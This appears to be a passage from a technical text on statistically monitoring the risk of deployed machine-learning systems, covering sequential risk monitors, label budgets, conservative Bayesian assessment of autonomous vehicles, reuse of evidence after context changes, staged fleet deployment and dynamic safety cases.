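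The conclusion holds for the future only if the distribution of demands and correct answers stays the same. If the risk drifts, a high stake in the reversed bet shows only that the risk was at or below the limit at least some of the time. An upper confidence sequence on the running risk is more informative, but it also bounds only an average over the past.

### How old successes hide a new problem

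A long good record makes the running risk slow to react. Suppose a system has a risk of 1% for 1,000 rounds, with one label per round, and the risk then jumps to 5%. After k more rounds, the running risk is

(10 + 0.05k) / (1,000 + k).

This exceeds a limit of 2% only when k is greater than 333. During those 333 rounds, the system is two and a half times as risky as allowed, yet its running risk is below 2%. After 10,000 good rounds, the delay would be 3,333 rounds. These figures assume that the operator knows the exact risk, and a monitor that has to estimate it from labels takes longer.

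Testing the current risk instead of the running risk helps, but a fixed bet can also delay the alarm after a period of low risk. In the example with a 10% limit, 200 labels at a risk of 5% shrink the stake to about a millionth of its starting value. If the risk then rises to 20%, the alarm takes about 360 labels instead of the 52 it would take without the earlier labels. Timans and colleagues therefore adjust λ to recent results and stop betting when the recent average is below the limit. The worst-case delay in their analysis is still longer when the shift comes late.

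They tested this on an image classifier that had to recognise outliers, with a 10% limit on the error rate and a 10% false-alarm probability. The share of outliers rose every 200 steps. An alarm based on the plain running average of the losses reacted quickly but raised too many false alarms. The alarm based on bets kept false alarms under control but took longer to react. The pattern was similar for satellite images that changed over five years and for a ship's gas turbine that slowly wore out. In all these experiments, the monitor received the correct answer after every decision.

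Operators can also restart the monitor regularly. If they restart it monthly with a false-alarm probability of 5% each time, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is up to 46%. Reducing the monthly probability to 0.42% keeps the yearly chance at 5%, but each month then needs about 1.8 times as many labels, because the logarithm that determines the number of labels grows from 3.0 to 5.5.

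Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more flexible remedy, which is to start a new test at every label and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. The guarantee then applies to the average time to a false alarm, which is at least 10,000 labels if each test has a false-alarm probability of 0.0001. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, instead compare a confidence sequence that runs forwards from the start with one that runs backwards from the present, and raise an alarm when the two no longer overlap. The expected delay in detecting a harmful shift is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

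### How many labels a strict limit takes

The simplest way to calculate the cost is Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only losses between 0 and 1. To estimate the risk to within a margin w on one side, with error probability α, the operator needs

ln(1/α) / (2w²)

labels. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000 labels and a margin of 0.0001 takes about 150 million. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many labels, compared with ten times as many for failure-free tests.

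Hoeffding's inequality is so expensive because it allows for the greatest possible variation, as if half the demands might fail. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use bounds that adapt to the variation actually observed. *Bernstein's inequality* shows roughly how much this can save. If v is the variance of a single loss, the number of labels is

ln(1/α) × (2v + 2w/3) / w².

For rare failures, v is almost equal to the failure probability. The table is for a failure probability equal to the margin.

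| Margin, or limit for failure-free tests | Labels by Hoeffding's inequality | Labels by Bernstein's inequality | Failure-free tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 800 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 million | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 150 million | 80,000 | 30,000 |

The Bernstein label counts are too low because the operator has to estimate the variance. All the label counts are for a single check at a planned time, and a confidence sequence needs more labels. The failure-free counts also assume that every test passes, but a system that only just meets its limit will almost always fail at least one.

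Collecting even 30,000 labels can be impractical when the hazard is rare. If a tyre blows out once every 16,278 kilometres on average, a fleet would have to drive about 490 million kilometres to record 30,000 blowouts. This would take 1,000 vehicles more than 13 years at 100 kilometres a day each. Labelled data from operation is therefore much better suited to frequent errors, such as those of an image classifier, than to blowouts, which an operator can simulate as often as necessary.

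Operators can use fewer labels if they only want to know whether something has changed. Prinster and colleagues compared their shift detector with the monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas at a false-alarm probability of 1% and a tolerance of zero. After the correct answers changed, the shift detector took an average of 116 observations to raise an alarm on medical spending data, while the other monitor took 537. On data about superconducting materials, the averages were 173 and 803. But the shift detector tests whether the errors still follow the expected distribution, not whether the risk exceeds a limit. It could raise an alarm when a classifier's error rate rises from 1% to 2%, even if the limit is 5%.

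### Using another model's answers alongside a few labels

Often an operator has many unlabelled inputs and only a few labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to supply provisional answers and the true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose that, judged by the provisional answers, the monitored classifier is wrong on 8% of the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs, its error rate is 9% judged by the provisional answers and 12% judged by the true labels. The provisional answers therefore underestimate the error rate by 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 8 + (12 − 9), or 11%.

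The correction makes the estimate unbiased, however bad the second model is. The method needs some true labels in every round, and the labelled and unlabelled inputs must come from the same use of the system. The operator must also choose the second model's weight before seeing the round's data. A poor second model can delay the alarm but cannot invalidate the false-alarm guarantee. Corrected losses can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and this wider range loosens the bound unless the provisional answers reduce the variation enough to compensate.

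Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per round. In an image experiment with gradually increasing noise, the running risk crossed the threshold in round 600. Their monitor raised an alarm around round 760, and a monitor that used only the labels did so around round 800. In a test with a language model that answered questions, the risk crossed the threshold in round 280. Their monitor raised an alarm around round 500, and the label-only monitor did so around round 530. The alarm came earlier when the second model was better. It came in round 450 on average with GPT-4.1, compared with round 509 with the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

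Using 15 unlabelled inputs per label shortened the delay modestly, by about 20% and 12% in the two main comparisons. These experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25% unless stated otherwise, and a stricter setting would lengthen the delays.

### Monitoring without any labels

When there are no labels from operation, an assumption has to take their place. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, study models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled inputs. Their monitor uses the model's own uncertainty instead of its errors. It flags every input on which the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and labelled data from before release show how often it flags answers that are right. For a classifier, the bound is then

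error rate ≥ share of inputs flagged in operation − share of inputs flagged before release although the answer was right.

If the monitor flagged 6% of inputs unnecessarily before release and now flags 30% of inputs, the error rate is at least 24%. This works only if unnecessary flags do not become too common. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the average share of inputs flagged unnecessarily in operation is at most the share before release plus the share of inputs with errors that the monitor misses. If fog makes the classifier unsure about animals it still recognises correctly, this assumption can fail and the monitor can raise a false alarm. The operator cannot check the assumption without labels.

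Confident errors are a problem even when the assumption holds. They raise the true error rate without adding flags, so the lower bound does not change and triggers no alarm. The classifiers that Li and colleagues trained with two digits swapped made such errors.

On images with severe noise, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for all four adaptation methods in the main comparison, and it raised no alarm when the changes were harmless. It also detected a model that had collapsed to putting every image in the same class. But for the unadapted model, the assumption failed throughout the severe-noise test. For methods that adapt only the model's last layer, the bound based on uncertainty was so loose that the alarm failed under severe shifts, and Schirmer and colleagues had to replace uncertainty with another measure. They warn that the delays may still be too long where late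 detection has serious consequences.

Models that adapt can also undermine monitors that do receive correct answers. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, examined forecasts of 96 time steps, where two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 true values. In a simulation without harmful change, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 to 58 or 59 out of 60. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee for a fixed model. On real data, the adaptive model adjusted to a lasting change within one forecast period, which removed the signal from its own monitor, while the original model's errors remained high. An operator can preserve that signal by keeping a frozen copy of the released model running, although the copy's errors indicate a change in use, not the risk of the adapted version.

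Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, estimate accuracy in operation with what amounts to two demand classes, inputs like the training data and inputs unlike it. A detector sorts the inputs, and a standard formula corrects for its mistakes:

share of shifted inputs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

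If the detector flags 34% of inputs, catches 90% of shifted ones and wrongly flags 20% of the others, the estimated share of shifted inputs is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 20%. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the network was right on 91% of familiar images and 31% of shifted ones. If 20% of the images are shifted, its estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.31, or 79%.

Across five sets of images, the estimates typically differed from the true accuracy by 0.01 to 0.1. That is good enough to decide whether a classifier is still worth running, but far too imprecise for a risk limit of 0.001. The method also assumes that the detector's two error rates stay constant and that the shifted images collected in advance resemble later ones. In images of the bowel, the network found growths correctly in 71% of cases from one outside collection but 33% from another. An operator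 who calibrated on the first collection and then received images like the second for half of all patients would expect an accuracy of 79% and get 60%.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also assigned illustrative medical costs to each outcome of the bowel examination and set the highest tolerable average at $1,925, roughly the cost of always involving a clinician. Without a safeguard, the system's average cost exceeded this limit once about 40% of the images had shifted. When a clinician reviewed every flagged image, the average stayed below the limit until about 90% had shifted. The estimate for the system without a safeguard was much too low when shifted images were common, which is when the operator most needs it.

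### From an alarm to additional tests

In the earlier examples, the risk bound rose because a class had too few tests, and more successful tests lowered it again. But an alarm from labelled operational data is evidence that the system fails too often, and passing more simulator tests does not cancel that evidence. Additional tests can locate the problem and later support a claim about a repaired version.

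The operator can start by comparing the error rate in the labelled data with the rate predicted from the class shares. With the German mix of cats and dogs, the classifier should be wrong on 9.3% of images. If the log contains more dogs and the re-weighted prediction rises to match the labelled error rate, the change of use explains the alarm, and the old test results for each class still apply. If the mix is unchanged but the labelled error rate is 14%, something has changed within the classes. The operator can then sort the labelled failures by class and run new tests where failures are more common than expected from the old results.

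The two detectors of Prinster and colleagues help the operator choose which kind of test to run. If they indicate unfamiliar inputs, the operator should collect new inputs of that kind. If they indicate that the correct answers have changed, the operator needs new reference answers before running any tests, because a test that uses the old ones may count a wrong answer as a pass.

A separate monitor for each class would show which class to test as soon as it raised an alarm. With 200 classes and a total false-alarm probability of 5%, each monitor gets 0.025%, and its stake must reach 4,000 instead of 20. This takes about 2.8 times as many labels from that class. If a class makes up 0.2% of use, random labelling supplies only about two labels from it per thousand demands labelled, so the operator would have to select demands from that class deliberately.

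## Reusing earlier evidence and limiting exposure after a change

When a tenth of demands shifts to sharp turns, the bound rises at once, but the 300 additional tests that would bring it back down take time. Until they are done, the operator can try to get more evidence from the old record or keep the vehicles away from demands that have too few tests.

### Keeping only the tests that fit

The simplest kind of reuse is to discard old tests until the rest match the new profile, as Miller and colleagues proposed. In the five-class example, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 0.016 from the 59 remaining tests.

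Discarding earlier evidence avoids having to judge whether the new use is harder than the old, but it also makes no use of such a judgement when one is available. An operator whose vehicles go from winter to summer driving may have good reasons to expect fewer failures, yet would still discard much of the record. Some standards are stricter still. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too harsh, because a small change makes old evidence less relevant but rarely useless. It is difficult to determine how much weight the old evidence should still carry.

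### Conservative Bayesian inference step by step

Conservative Bayesian inference, used earlier for correlated tests, can answer this question. Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain the basic method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), using the example of an autonomous vehicle that should cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States, who cause about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

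The assessor first states a belief that the available evidence can justify, in this case 90% confidence that the vehicle meets an engineering goal G of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would make it 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor does not specify how the probability is distributed below or above the goal.

Many priors fit this statement, and the method looks for the one that gives the lowest confidence after a clean record. That prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, because any safer vehicle would be more likely to produce the clean record. It puts the other 10% just above the required limit UB, where a bad vehicle has the best chance of looking good. If θ is the initial confidence in the goal, Bayes' theorem then gives, after n miles without a death,

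confidence = θ(1 − G)^n / (θ(1 − G)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − UB)^n).

Reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles, compared with 275 million for a classical confidence bound. With only 10% initial confidence in the goal, it takes 476 million. The method can therefore need fewer miles than the classical one, but any saving comes from the initial belief. The method also cannot support a limit stricter than the goal, however long the clean record.

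The worst prior depends on which quantity the assessor is calculating. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the prior above to calculate the expected failure rate can give a result that is too optimistic.

### Carrying a record into a new context

A system that moves to a new context has two unknown failure probabilities, one for the old context and one for the new. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, link them through the belief that the new context is no worse than the old, which the assessor holds with probability φ. Their example is a vehicle that operates in the same city, first in autumn and winter, then in spring and summer.

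They assume 80% confidence, in each context separately, that the vehicle fails in at most 0.0001 of driving scenarios. They set φ to 0.9 and the limit to 0.001. Their theorem defines the guaranteed confidence as the lowest value that any joint prior consistent with these three statements can give after failure-free scenarios in both contexts. They omit the proof, but Salako and colleagues had already derived the worst prior for this kind of case:

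| Prior probability | Old failure probability | New failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | just above 0.001 | just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |

A single success in the old context rules out the last row. After n_old and n_new failure-free scenarios, the odds that the vehicle meets the limit in the new context are approximately

0.7 exp(−0.0001 n_old) / (0.1 + 0.1 exp(−0.001 n_old)) × exp(0.0009 n_new).

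With 1,000 old and 200 new scenarios, the odds are 5.5 to 1, or 85% confidence. Without the old scenarios, the confidence would be 83%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report 90% with the old scenarios and 84% without them, and say that 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones. Their 90% cannot be the guaranteed minimum, because the prior in the table meets all their conditions and gives 85%. By the formula above, the 1,000 old scenarios replace about 160 new ones.

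The weight of old evidence depends on φ, the other beliefs and the length of the record. The framework has no separate discount factor for it. The next table varies only φ in the example.

| Confidence that the new context is no worse (φ) | New scenarios that 1,000 old ones replace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 894 |
| 0.95 | 531 |
| 0.90 | 163 |
| 0.85 | −151 |

In the last line, the assessor needs 151 more new scenarios than they would without the old record. Even modest doubt removes most of the benefit of using that record.

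A very long record can also help less than a short one. With φ at 0.9, the benefit peaks at about 2,200 old scenarios, which replace some 260 new ones. Beyond about 5,600 there is no benefit, and after 10,000 the guaranteed confidence before any new tests is 72%, below the 80% the assessor started with. As with correlated tests, the record eventually becomes too clean to be likely from a vehicle that only just meets its goal. Probability therefore shifts gradually to the third row of the prior, in which the old context is perfectly safe and the new one is not. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe the benefit as levelling off, but their example stops at 1,000 old scenarios. Zhao and colleagues had already found the later decline and called it a "too good to be true" case.

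If the evidence supports it, an assessor can avoid this by ruling out the combination of an excellent old context and a bad new one. Otherwise, the pessimistic answer is consistent with what the assessor has said.

The number of miles needed also depends on whether the assessor has separate confidence in the engineering goal for the new context. In the example with 69 million miles, Zhao and colleagues assume 90% confidence in the goal for the first city only. After 69 million miles there, the vehicle needs 19 million more in the second city if φ is 0.99, and around 170 million if φ is 0.8. If the assessor also had 90% confidence in the goal for the second city, 69 million miles in that city would be enough.

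### When "no worse than before" is justified

The weighted sum p_1 q_1 + … + p_m q_m gives one good argument for the belief. If use moves only from classes with higher failure probabilities to classes with lower ones, and the failure probability within each class stays the same, the overall failure probability cannot rise. Salako and colleagues use this argument to justify counting deliberately stressful tests as evidence about easier everyday use. It also applies to a vehicle that moves from the second city back to the first, where sharp turns are rare, provided that the vehicle is more likely to fail on sharp turns.

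That condition is easy to get wrong. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support their φ of 0.9 by assuming that adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. These shares make the belief more plausible, but the paper does not calculate 0.9 from them. Summer may still be riskier if the vehicle copes well with rain but badly with low sun or cyclists. The researchers leave deriving φ from a measured comparison of the two contexts to future work.

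Adding a safety monitor that can only increase interventions is another reason to believe the new system is no worse than the old one, since it should fail only where the old one also failed. Removing known defects is weaker evidence, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues suggest setting φ from how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. They also show that formal versions of this belief that look similar can support quite different claims, and they call it unethical to choose whichever gives the most favourable result.

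If the belief is false, the operator has tested the new context too little. In the example with a limit of 0.001, reaching 95% confidence without old evidence takes 1,731 failure-free scenarios in the new context. With 1,000 old scenarios and a φ of 0.99, it takes 836. If the vehicle actually fails in 0.2% of new scenarios, twice the limit, it would pass the longer series 3% of the time and the shorter one 19% of the time. The method gives the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's beliefs, but it doesn't check whether those beliefs are true.

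### Records that omit the type of failure

Old logs often lack details that matter later. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed.

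Four theorems give the guaranteed confidence for logs with and without the type of failure, under two kinds of prior belief. One kind sets a minimum only for the total failure probability, while the other sets a minimum for each type of failure, for example 10⁻¹⁵. If the monitor has never failed, all four theorems give the same confidence.

After one failure, the two calculations give different results. Suppose the log records a needless intervention. If the assessor has set no minimum for each type of failure, the most pessimistic belief is that a good monitor never intervenes needlessly and makes its rare errors only by missing dangers. Under that belief, the monitor cannot be a good one, and no number of later successes can restore confidence. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a good monitor could have missed a danger, so the same event counts less against it. Leaving out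 the type of failure therefore makes the monitor look better, even though the assessor uses the most pessimistic prior in both calculations.

With a minimum for each type, confidence can recover, but slowly. After about 9 × 10¹¹ successes and one failure, recovery takes about 10¹³ further successes if the assessor knows the type, roughly a thousand times as many as if the assessor ignores it. These numbers come from extreme assumptions and are not a forecast for any real monitor, but they show that a pessimistic prior protects the assessor only for the data and model used in the calculation.

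Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest confidence. For two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. Using the lowest confidence is safe because the confidence without labels is a weighted average of the confidences with labels, so it can't be below the lowest of them. The method doesn't cover wrong labels or a change of use. The theorems apply only while neither the software nor the environment changes, so an operator who moves to a new city also needs a justified link between the two contexts.

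### What survives retraining

Developers can reuse much of the test material after retraining a network, because the demand classes, the operational profile, the simulator and the stored inputs with their correct answers do not depend on the network's parameters. They can run the stored inputs on the new network straight away, as long as they kept those inputs out of its training data. However, the tests passed before retraining are results for the old network only.

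Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for a new version of the vehicle as for a new city, with φ as the confidence that the new version is no worse. This confidence is hard to justify for a retrained network, because retraining can change the network's output for any input. The best evidence is probably the system's record of past retrainings. If 2 of the last 20 made it worse, then by Laplace's rule the next one has a 3/22 chance of doing so, and φ is 0.86. With that φ, 1,000 old scenarios would not help in the example above.

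Earlier evidence about a conventional emergency brake may not hold after the network is replaced, even if the developers have not changed the brake. The new network makes different mistakes, and the brake may be worse at catching them. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a constant overall failure rate during retraining as a first approximation at best.

### Taking a weak class out of use

Limiting exposure works faster than the methods above, because the operator can remove a term from the weighted sum without new evidence about the vehicle. In the five-class example, class 3, sharp turns, has six tests and accounts for 10.2% of use, and the bound is 0.040. If a human driver takes over before every sharp turn, the learned system contributes nothing to failures in that class, and its bound returns to 0.001, counted per demand on the whole service.

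The bound is 0.0011 per demand that the system still handles, because the remaining shares must add up to 1 and each therefore grows by about 11%. An operator who has promised 0.001 per handled demand still needs 169 more tests in classes 1, 2 and 4. The human driver's failures also add to the passengers' risk, and routes that avoid sharp turns may contain more demands of other kinds.

The exclusion has to work almost every time. If the system recognises only 95% of sharp turns in advance, the other 5% still make up 0.5% of demands, and the bound is 0.0020. To keep the bound at 0.001, the system can miss no more than about 2% of sharp turns. Excluding roads on a map is therefore better than relying on a detector that must recognise a difficult situation as the vehicle approaches it.

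### Staged deployment

An operator can also enter a new area with a few vehicles and add more as the fleet accumulates safe operation. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast the fleet may grow. They ask how likely the fleet is to get through a further period without an accident, rather than bounding the failure probability.

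The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Otherwise it fails with some unknown probability on each demand. Let u be the chance that such a faulty system would have survived the operation so far. It then has a chance of u^(k+1) of surviving both that period and another k times as long. After an accident-free past, the chance of an accident-free future is at least the smallest value of

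(P + (1 − P)u^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)u)

for any u between 0 and 1. The result depends only on P and k. If P is 0.92, for example, the chance is at least 95% for a future period five times as long as the past. Bishop and colleagues call this period the confidence horizon.

A growing fleet uses up the horizon in fewer months. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months. This evidence supports another 600 vehicle-months, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If ten new vehicles join every month, the 600 vehicle-months last about ten months. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon from falling below 15.4 months.

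The formula applies only while the vehicles are used in the same way, so years of driving in Lübeck do not extend the horizon in Chandigarh. On the first day in a new city, there is no earlier driving there to count, and the assurance of future safety depends entirely on P. If P is too high, other road users bear the risk before anyone finds out.

It may be reasonable to assign a substantial probability to a self-driving metro train or a truck in a closed mine having no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues do not expect this for cars on public roads, so they use the same calculation there only as an approximation for early trials. They start from 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre. If one car then drives for a month without an accident, that justifies running three cars the next month, and then nine. The chance of an accident is at most 10% at each step,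 but over many steps the total can approach 20%, the assessor's original doubt that the rate was that low.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this kind of calculation to systems that have already failed a few times, so the analysis can continue after an accident. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) returns to the problem that an assessment made before operation may be wrong, citing the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

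### Estimating risk from moment to moment

Restrictions can also last for minutes. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that recalculates the risk as a vehicle drives and can trigger a stop when the risk passes a threshold. The method uses a *bow-tie diagram*, which shows how a threat can lead to an accident and which barriers could prevent it. For the simulated car in the paper, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles. The first barrier is the neural network that steers and slows the car, and the second is an automatic emergency brake.

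The collision rate is estimated by multiplying the rate of each threat by the chance that the network fails to deal with it, adding up the results, and multiplying the total by the chance that the brake also fails. These chances depend on current conditions, such as rain, blurred cameras or an alarm about unfamiliar images. Suppose a car meets one slow vehicle per minute. If the network fails in 5% of these encounters and the brake in 10%, the estimated rate is 0.005 collisions per minute. If rain and a blurred camera raise these figures to 20% and 50%, the rate rises to 0.1 collisions per minute, twenty times as high.

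Hartsell and colleagues used Laplace's rule to estimate the effect of most conditions from simulations. They then compared the predictions with the collisions in 608 simulated drives. The changing estimate fitted the results clearly better than a constant rate, even though they had calculated the constant rate from those same collisions. The estimate tended to be too high when it exceeded one collision per minute. The calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs took much longer.

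The simulated car crashed 0.83 times per minute on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare accidents. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random simulations would seldom produce an accident in a more mature system. The result is also an estimate without a confidence bound. The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently under given conditions, but they would not if, for example, one power fault disabled both the network and the brake.

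### Updating the safety case

A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) update the numbers in the safety case between missions. They are concerned with "practical drift", in which operators relax one precaution after another because nothing has gone wrong yet.

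In one example, an aircraft uses a neural network to follow the centre line while taxiing. If the markings are obscured, a safety barrier should switch the network off in time. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 development tests, or 75%. The operator then allows a later switch-off to speed up traffic, and the barrier fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. Combining the tests and operations gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. After a similar update for how often markings are obscured, the estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway rises from 0.000016 to 0.000024.

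The aircraft stays in the same official risk category, but the new probability is 1.49 times the approved one. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 0.00024, which is about 15 times the approved figure and exceeds the safety target. The calculation shows this before any aircraft has run off the runway, because single barriers fail much more often than accidents occur.

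The example probably understates the change. Denney and Pai count the six other taxi operations as successes of the barrier, but they assume that the markings were obscured only four times. In that case, the barrier failed every time it was needed, and its record is 24 successes in 36, or 67%. Their software passes only averages through the model, so it doesn't show how uncertain the ratio of 1.49 is after ten operations.

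Later work tries to track that uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) and *CUBICS* (2026) use subjective logic, a way of calculating with beliefs that keeps track of how much evidence supports each one. *CUBICS* also gives each kind of situation its own failure probability, so an operator could, for example, stop using a vehicle on wet roads at night but keep using it elsewhere.
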